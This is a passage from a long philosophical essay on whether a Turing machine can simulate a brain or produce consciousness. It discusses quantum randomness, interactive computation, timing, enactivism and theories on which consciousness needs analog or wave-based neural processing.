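Weaker generators can make a simulation give wrong results. In 1992 Alan Ferrenberg, David Landau and Joanna Wong found that a generator with a good reputation did this in a standard simulation of a magnet, because the simulation was sensitive to subtle correlations in the numbers. Anyone simulating a brain should therefore check the results with several generators.

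### Certifying quantum randomness

No statistical test of a device's output can rule out that the device is a good pseudo-random generator. Physicists have another way to check, based on a theorem John Bell proved in 1964. It can be described as a game that two devices, placed far apart, play as a team. In each round, each device receives a random 0 or 1 and has to answer 0 or 1 before a signal could travel between them. They win if their answers match, except when both receive 1, in which case they win if their answers differ.

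Suppose each device's answers are settled in advance. Let *a*₀ and *a*₁ be one device's answers to 0 and 1, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ the other's. To win every time, they need

*a*₀ = *b*₀, *a*₀ = *b*₁, *a*₁ = *b*₀ and *a*₁ ≠ *b*₁.

The three equalities make all four answers the same, which contradicts *a*₁ ≠ *b*₁. The devices can therefore satisfy at most three of the four conditions and win at most 75% of the time. If they measure entangled particles, quantum mechanics allows them to win about 85% of the time.

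If two devices win significantly more than 75% of many rounds, a shared list of answers alone can't explain the result. Physicists can then calculate how unpredictable the answers are, even if they don't trust the manufacturer. But they must assume that no signal passes between the devices and that the questions are independent of whatever influences the answers.

In 2025 Gautam Kavuri and colleagues described a public service in Colorado that generates random numbers in this way from entangled photons. In its first 40 days it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, producing 512 certified bits each time. In another 2025 experiment, Minzhao Liu and colleagues certified 71,313 bits from a quantum computer with 56 qubits (quantum bits). They gave the computer problems it could answer quickly and, instead of using Bell's theorem, assumed that no classical machine could have produced answers as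 good in the time allowed.

These certificates concern unpredictability and not uncomputability, which no finite string of bits can show.

### Are quantum outcomes uncomputable?

If quantum outcomes are like fair coin tosses, an endless series of them is uncomputable with probability 1. Abbott and colleagues want to show something stronger, that the series is guaranteed to be uncomputable. They start from the Kochen–Specker theorem, which shows that for some sets of quantum measurements, the results cannot all have definite values in advance if each value is independent of which other measurements are made with it. The theorem does not identify which results are indefinite, so Abbott and colleagues strengthen it to identify them.

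They propose a generator that prepares a particle with a spin of 0 along one axis and then measures its spin along a perpendicular axis. The result is +1 or −1, with equal probability. By their theorem, neither result has a definite value beforehand, even if the apparatus is misaligned by as much as 30 degrees. They then argue as follows:

1. Suppose the generator ran for ever and produced a computable sequence.
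2. Then some program would correctly give every result in advance.
3. If a program gives every result in advance, each result had a definite value before the measurement.
4. But these results had no definite values.
5. So the sequence is not computable.

The same reasoning implies that no program could correctly give even an infinite selection of the results.

The weak point is step 3. A fair coin could in principle land heads for ever. The probability of this is zero, but Abbott and colleagues emphasise that zero probability does not mean impossible. Anyone who thinks such a coincidence could happen will reject step 3, because a program could then match the results by luck. The guarantee therefore depends on both quantum mechanics and an assumption about what perfect prediction would show, which Abbott and colleagues state explicitly.

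*How Real is Incomputability in Physics?* (2023) describes a generator of this kind made from superconducting circuits and presents its output as experimental evidence of strong incomputability. Such an experiment produces only finite data, so it can support the physical theory behind the argument but cannot detect incomputability directly. A brain also uses only finitely many chance events, so the result is irrelevant to simulating one.

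### Quantum physics without chance

Some accounts of quantum mechanics contain no fundamental chance. In David Bohm's version, every particle always has an exact position, and a wave guides it deterministically. Results look random only because nobody can know the starting positions precisely enough. Gisin, who doubts that positions have infinitely many digits, would reintroduce chance. In the many-worlds interpretation, the quantum state also changes deterministically, and every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe. Observers cannot predict which result they will see, because each branch will contain a successor of them.

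Abbott and colleagues' argument does not apply to Bohm's theory, in which a measurement's result can depend on which other measurements accompany it, or to many-worlds, in which a measurement has no single result.

Experiments have not ruled out either account. If consciousness required fundamental chance, we could refute both just by noticing that we are conscious, and it is hard to believe that a question in physics could be settled so easily. A theorist could instead propose that consciousness requires unpredictability or the right statistics, which brains would have on every account, but a deterministic machine can produce those too.

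### Feynman's and Deutsch's standards

No simulation can be expected to predict chance events. In a 1981 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman described two things a computer could do instead. It could calculate the probability of each result, or it could imitate nature by producing results with the same frequencies over many runs. Feynman preferred imitation. He also wanted the computer to grow only in proportion to the region of space and time it simulates. He argued that a classical computer could not meet this standard for quantum physics.

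In his 1985 paper, Deutsch defined a machine's simulation of a system as perfect if the machine's inputs and outputs are indistinguishable from the system's. For a random process, the outputs must have the same probabilities. A deterministic Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate even a single coin toss, because it always gives the same output when it starts in the same state with the same input.

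Adding a fair coin removes this obstacle. To produce an event with probability 1/3, for example, a machine can use the binary expansion 0.010101… and toss the coin until a toss differs from the corresponding digit, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If that toss is 0, the event happens. If it is 1, the event does not happen. The probability of the event is

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3,

and the machine needs only two tosses on average. The method works for every computable probability, which is why Braverman and colleagues could include random bits in their version of the physical Church–Turing thesis.

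### The cost of simulating quantum systems

A program can simulate a quantum computer by keeping a list of amplitudes, numbers whose squared sizes give the probabilities of the results. Two qubits have four possible results, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If they start as 00, the amplitudes are (1, 0, 0, 0). Putting the first qubit into an equal superposition changes the list to about (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). Flipping the second qubit if the first is 1 then changes the list to (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71). Squaring these numbers gives a 50% chance of 00 and a 50% chance of 11, so the qubits are entangled. The program can then flip a coin to choose between the two results.

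This method works for any number of qubits, but each extra qubit doubles the list. For 50 qubits there are 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 10¹⁵, which would fill 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. For 300 qubits there are more amplitudes than atoms in the observable universe. A program can save memory by adding up contributions to each amplitude one at a time, but then the running time grows exponentially.

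A Turing machine can therefore simulate quantum systems of this kind, although the simulation may take too much time or memory to be practical. For a brain, this limit matters only if large superpositions survive in it and affect what it does, as they do according to Orch OR. Even then, a quantum computer might simulate the brain efficiently.

A theorem from November 2026 clarifies when quantum computers can be much faster than classical ones, as measured by how many bits of its input an algorithm has to read. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) presents the proof, which instances of an unreleased Anthropic model found and the proof checker Lean verified. If a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question after reading its input *T* times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2*T*. Turturean proves that if such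 a polynomial varies much from one input to another, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. A classical algorithm can read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter.

On most inputs, the number of bits the classical algorithm has to read grows no faster than a fixed power of *T*. For *T* = 10, the proven upper limit is about 7 × 10³⁴ reads to estimate the probability to within 0.1 on 90% of inputs. Though large, this limit rules out an exponential quantum advantage in the number of bits read. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring escapes the limit because it relies on a repeating pattern that very few inputs have. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, add that the corresponding claim is false for search problems, in which the algorithm has to find a solution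 instead of answering yes or no.

The theorem counts only reads and ignores the calculations between them, so it does not reduce the computation needed to simulate 50 qubits. It does mean that a quantum brain would not automatically have an exponential advantage over a classical one. Any such advantage would depend on the problems the brain was solving.

### Live bits and recorded bits

A theorist could accept all this and still say that a conscious mind needs real randomness, however well a machine imitates it. Percy notes that requiring an actual quantum event would weaken substrate neutrality. A thought experiment helps test whether the requirement is plausible.

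Imagine two identical artificial brains, called Live and Replay, which need random bits to reproduce synaptic noise. Live gets its bits from a quantum source, and a recorder stores them. The next day, Replay starts in the same state as Live did and receives the same bits in the same order, along with the same sensory input. If Live tastes some coffee and says that it is too bitter, Replay does the same a day later. Replay still works out each state from the one before, so unlike a film of Live, it would have responded to tea as Live would have if someone had given it tea instead.

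If consciousness requires chance at the moment of experience, Live may be conscious but Replay is not. Yet both go through the same states for the same internal reasons, have the same memories and make the same reports. If an engineer switched Live from the source to a recording of the bits it was about to receive, nothing it thought or said would reveal the change.

Live might have gone on differently, while Replay could not, because its bits already existed. This difference is in where the bits came from. The two brains would respond in the same way to any other series of bits.

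A theorist could also count the quantum source as part of Live, but would then have to say how recent the chance event must be, because Replay's bits came from a quantum source too. Even Live's bits take a few nanoseconds to travel along a wire. If a delay of nanoseconds preserves consciousness and a delay of a day removes it, then consciousness must either stop suddenly at some length of delay or fade as the delay grows, and no behaviour or report would show at what delay this happens.

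In a biological brain, the chance events would happen inside the synapses rather than in a separate box. This makes the recording harder to imagine but doesn't change the argument, because one could in principle make each synapse follow a recorded series of releases and failures.

The thought experiment does not prove that Replay is conscious. A theorist can consistently deny that it is, just as one can claim that experience depends on the fortieth digit of a voltage. But the theorist would need some reason to think that chance matters in itself, apart from its effects.

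### Free will and uncopyable states

Libertarians about free will have such a reason. They hold that people sometimes act freely and that nobody could do so if earlier events had already settled what they would do. Robert Kane gives the example of a businesswoman who is hurrying to a meeting when she sees someone being attacked. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting, and chance events in her brain leave open which effort will succeed. Kane argues that whichever she does, she does it for her own reasons, so she is responsible for it. On this view the difference between Live and Replay matters, because the recording has already settled what Replay will choose.

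The usual objection is that chance gives a person no more control than determinism would. Peter van Inwagen imagines God returning the world to the moment before a choice a thousand times. If the person stops to help in about half of the replays and walks on in the rest, what she does in any one replay looks like luck. Kane replies that when someone succeeds at what she was trying to do, her success is not mere luck, even if she might have failed.

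Even if libertarians are right about freedom, their argument applies to consciousness only if conscious beings must be free. That is doubtful, because people are conscious of pains and sounds they did not choose. Replay would also have the same thoughts about its choices as Live, including the belief that those choices were open.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) agrees that ordinary quantum chance has nothing to do with freedom, since a radioactive atom follows known probabilities and is in that sense mechanical. He is interested instead in Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which nobody can reliably assign probabilities. He suggests that brains might be unpredictable in this stronger way because of "freebits", quantum states left over from the early universe whose probabilities nobody could know. A freebit might affect a molecule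 in a neuron, and the brain could amplify the effect until it changed a decision.

The idea relies on the no-cloning theorem, which says that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a device copied 0 as 00 and 1 as 11. Quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately, so the device would turn an equal superposition of 0 and 1 into an equal superposition of 00 and 11. Two independent copies of the original state would be an equal superposition of 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the device fails to copy it. If freebits mattered to a person's choices, nobody could scan that person's brain and make a copy good enough to predict those choices.

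This is the best argument that physics might prevent a computer from imitating a particular brain. A machine with a coin can match a process only if the process has probabilities. Recording a freebit would not preserve it either, because the recording would store only a measurement result, not the quantum state.

But in Aaronson's account, freebits threaten only the simulation of a particular brain, not of something brain-like that could pass Turing's test. A Turing machine could still reproduce what a particular brain did if any finite series of the freebits' effects on it were written on the machine's tape. Aaronson also treats this kind of unpredictability as necessary for free will, not as an explanation of experience, and he remains sceptical of the freebit picture as a whole.

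Aaronson considers the objection that if a program consulted an unpredictable gerbil before each decision, the combination would be unpredictable, but the gerbil would hardly make the program free. He replies that one could separate the program from the gerbil and replace the gerbil with a random-number generator, whereas a brain may have no clean boundary between its calculations and its unpredictable physics. Whether it has one is an empirical question. Aaronson accepts that the freebit picture would be false if neuroscientists could predict the probabilities of a person's choices as well as engineers can predict those of a computer with a random-number generator.

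## Interactive computation and coupling with the world

Besides random disturbances, a brain constantly receives new sights and sounds from its surroundings. Many of these depend on what the person has just done, such as turning to see who is speaking. A textbook Turing machine, by contrast, has all its input on the tape before the first step and receives no more while it runs.

The restriction comes from the problem Turing wanted to solve. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind…*, trace it to David Hilbert, who asked for a method of deciding whether a formula follows from given axioms. Any such question takes finitely many symbols to write down and needs a single answer, and nothing that happens during the computation affects that answer. Turing's machine therefore turns one finite string into another, and it starts each new problem with no memory of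 the last one.

### Driving home from work

In *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms* (1997), the computer scientist Peter Wegner argued that this model leaves out most of what computers now do. For example, a routine that reports a bank balance gives different answers on different days because the balance depends on deposits and withdrawals that the routine cannot predict or control. Wegner concluded that algorithms cannot express the behaviour of such systems. He agreed with Penrose that Turing machines cannot model the physical world, but he thought interactive machines could, and that they might think.

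Wegner and Dina Goldin developed the argument in a 2008 paper, *The Interactive Nature of Computing*, which disputes the belief that a Turing machine can do anything a computer can do. One of their examples is driving home from work, which *Challenges On The Interactive Nature of Computing* (2021) turns into an exercise for readers. The input is the locations of work and home, and the output is a record of the steering wheel's angle and the pressure on the pedals throughout the drive. To produce this record in advance, a machine would also need as input what every pedestrian was going to do. Some pedestrians will react to the car, so part of that input does not exist until the drive is under way.

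Goldin's model of an interactive computer is the persistent Turing machine, which has an input tape, an output tape and a work tape. In each exchange it reads an input, computes, and writes an output. Unlike an ordinary Turing machine, it keeps the contents of its work tape for the next exchange.

Suppose a persistent Turing machine controls a car's brakes. Once a second it receives the distance in metres to the car in front, and it stores the previous distance. It brakes if the gap would close in less than six seconds at the current rate.

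| Memory | Input | Gap shrinks by | Time to close the gap | Output | New memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 4 metres a second | 9 seconds | don't brake | 36 |
| 36 | 30 | 6 metres a second | 5 seconds | brake | 30 |
| 30 | 28 | 2 metres a second | 14 seconds | don't brake | 28 |

The output depends on memory as well as input. If the machine had remembered 31 instead of 36, an input of 30 would not have made it brake. The output also affects the next input, since the last distance would have been shorter if the car had not braked.

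### What each exchange computes

None of this takes the machine beyond ordinary computation:

1. When an exchange begins, the memory and the input are both finite strings.
2. The machine follows its finite table of rules until it has written an output and a new memory, which are also finite strings.
3. So each exchange computes a Turing-computable function *F*, where (new memory, output) = *F*(memory, input).
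4. The second exchange applies *F* to the memory that the first one left. The second output is therefore a Turing-computable function of the starting memory and the first two inputs.
5. In the same way, the hundredth output is a Turing-computable function of the starting memory and the first hundred inputs.

If an interactive machine's outputs form an uncomputable sequence, its inputs must be uncomputable too. Wegner's simplest interactive machine just repeats whatever it receives. Connected to an endlessly tossed coin, it would pass on an uncomputable sequence, but a length of wire would do the same. Wegner compares the machine to a person who knows nothing about chess but plays two masters at once, copying each master's moves onto the other's board. This person can expect to win half the games by relying entirely on the masters' skill.

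Wegner also argued that no finite tape can hold an interactive machine's input, because someone outside can always add to the input. That is true of an endless stream, but at any moment the machine has received only a finite part of it.

### Wegner's critics

Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, replied that interaction machines cannot compute any function that Turing machines can't. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, build a persistent Turing machine by making a simple change to an ordinary three-tape machine. Every rule that would have made the machine halt now returns it to its starting state, and it then reads the next input with its old working tape intact.

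They also describe a way to turn interactive input into fixed input. Someone records every keystroke a computer receives during its working life, then gives the whole recording to an identical computer, which will go through the same states and produce the same outputs. Programmers have long tested software this way.

However, it matters that the recording exists only after the interaction is over. A commenter on a blog post about Wegner and Goldin compared interaction to cross-examining a witness, where a lawyer would much rather choose each question after hearing the last answer than write out twenty questions beforehand. But the lawyer could prepare a complete plan, with a next question for every possible series of answers. If all the answers are "yes" or "no", a plan for twenty questions contains 1,048,575 entries. An ordinary program is a compact plan of this kind, fixed in advance but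 specifying a response to every input that might arrive.

In the post itself, Computational Complexity's *Principles of Problem Solving* (2006), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow admits that Turing's original machine does not model interaction. He points out that it doesn't model random-access memory or multiple processors either, but can simulate the computations of all three. Wegner and Goldin had cited Turing's 1936 paper in their support because it mentions "choice machines", which pause for an outside operator to make a choice. Fortnow answers that the same paper shows how an ordinary machine can simulate these.

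Goldin replied in the comments that some critics called the argument wrong and others called it trivial, and that it could hardly be both. But the argument combines two claims. The first, that a textbook Turing machine cannot exchange messages while it runs, is true and not very surprising. The second, that exchanging messages lets a machine compute new functions, is false unless something outside supplies the uncomputable part. Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, parodied the move from the first claim to the second with a machine that supposedly outdoes Turing's because it can also make toast. Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin (2012) still defended the stronger claim after this criticism, arguing in *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines* that interaction machines can accept any set of strings, including uncomputable ones.

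Cockshott and Michaelson do find something useful in the distinction. Suppose a computer starts with a blank disk and a start-up chip that holds 524,288 bits. If it never receives any input, the disk can only ever contain about as much information as the chip did, because a program no longer than the chip's contents could reproduce everything on it. Once people start typing and the computer goes online, the disk fills with information that no program on the chip could have generated. Brains similarly take in information that isn't in a person's genes, such as the faces of school friends.

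### Machines that change as they run

An interactive machine can compute more than a Turing machine can if someone keeps altering it. In *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann consider a personal computer that runs forever and whose owner sometimes upgrades its hardware or software. They represent the upgrades as advice, like the extra strings that gave neural networks with real weights their power. The advice may depend on the time but not on the current input, and its length may grow no faster than some power of the time. These limits prevent the owner from typing in the answers to pending questions.

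Even with limited advice, a machine can solve a version of the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program halts when its input is its own code. For each program length, the advice is the program of that length that runs longest before halting on its own code. To test another program of the same length, the machine runs the two side by side, each on its own code. If the advice program halts first, the other will never halt.

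The right advice exists for every length, but no Turing machine can find it for all of them. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann say their result doesn't let anyone solve an undecidable problem chosen in advance. An observer could describe the upgrades only after they had happened. They add that if the machine has a limited lifespan, its whole computation stays within what standard Turing machines can do. A brain also changes in ways that its earlier state did not determine, for example after an injury or a new drug, but only finitely many times in a finite life.

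### Seven variations and expressive power

Petters and Jung accept all this. They say they are not claiming any form of hypercomputation, and they list seven ways to vary a Turing machine, none of which changes what is computable.

| Variation | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Input during the computation, and memory of past exchanges | A program that keeps a tally of the questions people ask it |
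| Concurrency | Several processes running at once and exchanging messages | Computers on the internet |
| Continuity | Running indefinitely with no final output | An operating system |
| Real time | A clock | Telling a double-click from two separate clicks |
| Richer input | Sensors and endless streams of data | A camera |
| Indeterminacy | True random numbers | A hardware random-number generator |
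| Self-reflection | Examining the structure of programs, including its own | A LISP routine that can tell whether its caller wrote 7 or 3 + 4 |

Petters and Jung think these variations increase expressive power, meaning the range of processes and structures that a kind of computation can represent. They compare Turing machines to bricks. All bricks are alike in the ways that matter to a builder, but that doesn't make all houses alike, and studying single bricks would not explain how an arch stays up. They think consciousness and meaning are like properties of houses, and can't be explained by the operation of a Turing machine alone.

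Expressive power may not be the right thing to look for in a mind. The idea comes from the computer scientist Matthias Felleisen, who used it to compare programming languages. Roughly, a feature adds expressive power if removing it would force programmers to reorganise whole programs. In a language with no lasting memory, for instance, a programmer who wants to count something has to pass the count from every routine to the next. This makes the program harder to write, but the user sees the same numbers. Likewise, two scientists could describe the same brain in languages of different expressive power, and their choice of language would not change how conscious the brain is.

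The variations do matter as differences in organisation. Campero and colleagues note that a serial machine cannot use a parallel machine's methods, so someone who thinks that consciousness depends on the algorithm could require many simultaneous processes or a lasting memory. A textbook Turing machine would not meet that requirement. But digital computers already do everything given as an example in the table. Requiring all seven variations would exclude digital computers only if "richer input" had to include exact real numbers.

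Petters and Jung also use the distinction against Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that running a program cannot produce understanding. They reply that he cannot use the Church–Turing thesis to extend this conclusion to every kind of computation. This removes one argument for the broader conclusion, but Searle could give the person a notebook, a clock and a live video feed, and ask again where the understanding is.

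### Late answers and long pauses

The theory of Turing machines measures time in steps rather than seconds. In 2002, Eliasmith objected to basing a theory of mind on the equivalence of such machines, partly because doing so ignores run time. Two machines can compute the same function even if one takes a second and the other a century, but an animal has to notice a predator in time to survive.

A Turing machine can take account of time if each input comes with a time stamp. Given clicks at 0.0 and 0.3 seconds, it can classify them as a double-click. But its answer may come too late to be useful. For example, if the command to brake comes a second late, a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers another 15 metres before it starts to slow down.

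Campero and colleagues discuss Ritchie and Klein's proposal that correct timing is part of what a real-time computer computes. On this account, a machine that goes through the right states too slowly has not done the computation. This weakens the idea that computation is independent of its material, since a computer made of water pipes could work out when to brake, but too slowly to drive the car. Campero and colleagues see the proposal as a richer notion of computation that leaves the spirit of functionalism intact. The timing requirement also poses no special problem for electronics, because transistors switch in less than a billionth of a second, while a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. A detailed simulation of a whole brain might still run far slower than the brain itself.

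Derek Shiller, one of Campero's co-authors, has asked what would happen if someone paused a computation halfway through an experience and left it for a thousand years. The experience might last the whole time, or the subject might feel nothing during the pause. Shiller also imagines a computer whose clock ticks once every thousand years, and asks whether its experiences would come and go.

When the paused program resumes, its memory is exactly as it was, so it finishes the sentence it was producing and reports no gap unless it reads a clock. An ordinary processor switches between programs many times a second, so each program spends much of its time suspended. A theorist could still say that the longer pause destroyed the experience, but would have to explain why these shorter pauses do not.

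One possible answer is that a pause matters when it is long enough for the world to change. It is dangerous for a driver to stop thinking for a second, but a pause of a hundred-thousandth of a second makes no difference. If so, timing matters because of the mind's connection with its surroundings. If a simulated driver and a simulated road are paused together, they stay in step.

Timing inside the brain may matter as well. Petters and Jung mention the binding problem, the question of how an object's colour, shape and movement come together in a single experience. Some researchers think the answer involves neurons being active at the same moment. But slowing all the brain's processes equally would preserve this relative timing. It is much harder to see why consciousness should require those processes to take a fixed number of seconds.

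### Does a mind need a world?

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that cognition may be less like a computer than like the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. The engine turns a spindle that carries two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. A computer could do the same job by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. In Watt's governor, the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine affect each other continuously, without any such sequence of steps. Van Gelder thought that brains, bodies and environments affect one another in the same way.

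Enactivists go further and hold that experience is something a creature does in dealing with its surroundings, not something that happens inside its head. Petters and Jung cite Schlesinger and Parisi's distinction between offline and online sampling, which helps explain the appeal of this view. In offline sampling, a system receives a series of separate inputs, and its responses don't affect what comes next, as in many psychology experiments. In online sampling, which makes up most of waking life, each response helps determine the next input, as when someone moves closer to read a sign.

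According to Campero and colleagues, "enactivism" covers several objections to digital consciousness. The objection may be that coupling with the world is uncomputable, as Landgrebe and Smith believe, that it is essentially analog, or that only a living system can have the right kind of coupling. The claim that consciousness requires interaction is separate from all of these.

Dreaming is the most familiar counterexample. During vivid dreams the brain shuts out most sensory input and the muscles are largely paralysed, so the dreamer's actions do not change their sensory input, yet the dreamer is plainly conscious. An enactivist can answer that the brain still interacts with the rest of the body, or that people can dream only because they have spent years interacting with the world while awake. The second answer requires only past coupling, so it would allow a digital system with a suitable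 history to be conscious while disconnected.

Another reply is to simulate the environment too. Suppose the surroundings also follow a computable rule *G*, so that

(new surroundings, next input) = *G*(surroundings, output).

A Turing machine can apply *F* and *G* alternately. If its tape starts with the mind's memory, the state of the surroundings and the first input, it needs no further input from outside. In the driving example, the machine would simulate both the driver and the street, including pedestrians who jump out of the way. Wegner himself noted that interactive systems can combine into one that is not interactive.

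A mind does not need an exact copy of this particular world, any more than it needs to copy one particular brain, so it does not matter that nobody could write down the world's exact state. The world may also contain chance events, but random bits can imitate those. An enactivist may insist that only contact with a real environment counts. If so, a person whose surroundings were secretly replaced with a perfect simulation that sent the same signals along the same nerves would lose consciousness while continuing to talk normally about the view. Anyone who finds that incredible has reason to think that the pattern of interaction matters more than what the person is interacting with.

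Digital computers also interact with the world. Campero and colleagues observe that operating systems and AI models keep receiving input while they run, so the objection applies more to the textbook definition of an algorithm than to actual software. Digital computers now drive taxis in several cities, and what a taxi's cameras record next depends on how the computer steers. An enactivist who denies that these taxis are conscious must rely on something besides interaction, such as a body that has to keep itself alive.

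## Theories on which consciousness needs analog processing

A driverless taxi's computer also lacks continuous processing. Its circuits treat every voltage as a 0 or a 1, while the voltage across a neuron's membrane can take any value within a range. According to several current theories, consciousness depends on the kind of analog processing that neurons seem to do.

The claim that consciousness needs analog processing could mean that brains compute functions no Turing machine can compute. It could also mean that a Turing machine could calculate everything a brain does, but would only represent the process that matters for consciousness, not carry it out. Or it could mean that a digital machine could do the brain's job but would use far too much energy. None of the leading theorists clearly makes the first claim. Their claims are about how brains work and how much energy a digital machine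 would need to do the same thing.

### Analog does not mean continuous

The philosopher Corey Maley argued in 2011 that a representation is analog if some physical property of it rises or falls with the quantity it represents, as the height of the liquid in a thermometer does with temperature. A digital representation uses numerals, and the numeral 10 need not be taller or heavier than the numeral 9. Maley also argued that it is a mistake to use "analog" to mean "continuous", as people often do.

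A slide rule is a simple analog computer. Each number's distance from the start of the scale is proportional to its logarithm, so one can multiply by adding lengths. On a scale a metre long, 2 is at 30.1 centimetres and 3 is at 47.7 centimetres. Putting these lengths end to end gives 77.8 centimetres, where the scale reads 6. If the slide could move only in one-millimetre steps, it would have only about a thousand positions, but the rule would still multiply by adding lengths, so it would still be analog in Maley's sense.

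A Turing machine could simulate the clicking slide rule without rounding error, because the rule moves in discrete steps. So even if consciousness needs analog representation, it may not need anything continuous. A theorist who thinks it does need continuity has to explain what continuity adds, given that noise limits neural signals to a few digits of precision.

In 2018 Maley applied this account to the brain. He counts the firing rate of a muscle receptor as analog because it rises as the muscle stretches further, even though each nerve impulse, or spike, is a separate event.

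### Spikes that are not digits

Gualtiero Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argue in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013) that neural computation is a distinct kind, neither digital nor analog.

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated a spike as a 1 and the absence of a spike as a 0. This works only if something divides time into intervals. Suppose a neuron fires at 3, 11 and 14 milliseconds. With intervals of 4 milliseconds, the spikes become 1011. With intervals of 5 milliseconds, they become 101, because the last two spikes fall in the same interval. Piccinini and Bahar find no clock in the brain that would make one reading correct, and nothing that would mark where a string of digits begins or ends. A spike train's effect on other neurons depends mostly on its rate and timing, which vary by degrees.

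They deny that the brain is analog because they use "analog" for computers that work on continuous variables, and spikes are all-or-nothing events. Their disagreement with Maley is therefore partly about what the word means. Both sides agree that the brain does not manipulate strings of digits.

None of this makes the brain a hypercomputer or ties its computation to living tissue. Piccinini and Bahar define computation as medium-independent, meaning that its rules depend only on certain differences between signals and not on what carries them. Other materials could therefore carry rates and timings too. Kirkpatrick's *Biological computation* (2022) proposes a weaker property for living things, "medium flexibility", partly because computing and acting can be the same event in an organism. Piccinini and Bahar's paper is about cognition in general, so applying it to consciousness would require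 showing that experience depends on the kind of signal and not just on what the signals achieve.

### Biological computationalism

Milinkovic and Aru (2025), in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, do connect the brain's style of computing to consciousness. They think that three features of it may be necessary:

- It is hybrid. Spikes are discrete, but they depend on voltages, chemical gradients and electric fields that vary continuously.
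- It is inseparable across scales. The same program can run on many different chips, but in a brain a change to the ion channels or the dendrites also changes the computation.
- It is shaped by energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and Milinkovic and Aru think this scarcity forced it to reuse the same processes at several scales.

One of their examples, neurons that never spike, combines all three. These neurons gather spikes from many others and pass on a smoothly varying voltage, which can carry more bits per second while using less energy.

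Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* quotes their conclusion that "the substrate is the algorithm". But in an essay for SciTechDaily, they say that a machine built from materials other than carbon might qualify if it computed in the same way, and Milinkovic suggests chips that imitate neurons or devices that use fluids or fields. Even then, the three features would be "at best necessary" for consciousness.

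In a talk about the paper, Milinkovic says that biological computation may be "structurally inequivalent" to computation in the Church–Turing sense. The reasons he gives do not support a claim of hypercomputation. For example, he points out that a dendrite's response can depend on the order in which signals arrived, not only on the state one step earlier. A program can handle this by storing the history as part of its present state. If a dendrite responds only when signal A comes before signal B, the program needs just one extra bit to record whether A has arrived.

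The remaining claim is that digital machines only approximate continuous processes, while brains actually undergo them. This is true, but it does not show that the difference matters for consciousness. The point about energy doesn't show this either, because it may explain why brains evolved this way, but a machine with a larger power supply would not have the same energy limits.

Milinkovic and his colleagues offer some evidence about consciousness by measuring how closely small-scale and large-scale brain activity depend on each other. The two were more integrated in wakefulness than under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, while ketamine sometimes preserved or increased the integration. Ketamine often causes vivid dreams, so this result fits the theory. But integration was also lower in REM sleep, when people dream most vividly, and mostly lower under a powerful psychedelic. The measure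 may therefore track whether people are awake and aware of their surroundings rather than whether they are conscious.

### Computing with brain waves

Earl Miller, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy, neuroscientists at MIT's Picower Institute, proposed in 2026 that the brain does analog computation with travelling waves of electrical activity. According to the institute's account, they think consciousness arises when these waves bring the cortex into an organised, unified state. Unlike Orch OR, their theory needs no quantum effects.

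Waves can compute because they add and subtract where they meet. Take two waves of height 1 and the same frequency, with the second ahead of the first by an angle φ. Their sum is

sin(ω*t*) + sin(ω*t* + φ) = 2 cos(φ/2) × sin(ω*t* + φ/2),

which is a wave of height 2 cos(φ/2). If the waves are in step, the height is 2. If they are 90 degrees apart, it is about 1.41, and if they are 180 degrees apart, they cancel. A smooth change in timing therefore produces a smooth change in the result.

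In an earlier lecture, which the Picower Institute also describes, Miller suggested that slower waves, of about 15 to 35 cycles per second, carry goals and rules, while faster waves, of about 35 to 60, carry information from the senses. The slower waves would work like stencils, determining where in the cortex the faster ones can be strong. When someone needs to recall the specials at a restaurant, the slower waves would weaken, allowing the faster ones to retrieve that information.

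Recordings from Miller's laboratory and others support the link between these rhythms and memory. The main evidence about consciousness comes from anaesthesia. Miller and the anaesthetist Emery Brown found that three drugs with different molecular targets disrupt the waves in similar ways. The laboratory also found that different anaesthetics push waves out of phase with each other.

But anaesthetics change much else, and the waves might be only a by-product of neurons firing together. Scientific American's *“Traveling” Brain Waves May Be Critical for Cognition* quotes the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski saying that the average researcher in the field would compare them to an engine's hum. Experiments that apply electric fields are better evidence that the waves have effects of their own. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (2026) describes work by Frohlich and colleagues, who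 changed the activity of slices of cortex with fields as weak as half a volt per metre. *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience* (2026) reports that stimulating the visual cortex with out-of-phase currents at 40 cycles per second can bias which of two interpretations of an ambiguous image people see. The timing between rhythms can apparently affect experience, but this doesn't show that the brain uses timing to calculate. Miller says that direct evidence of analog computation is still to come.

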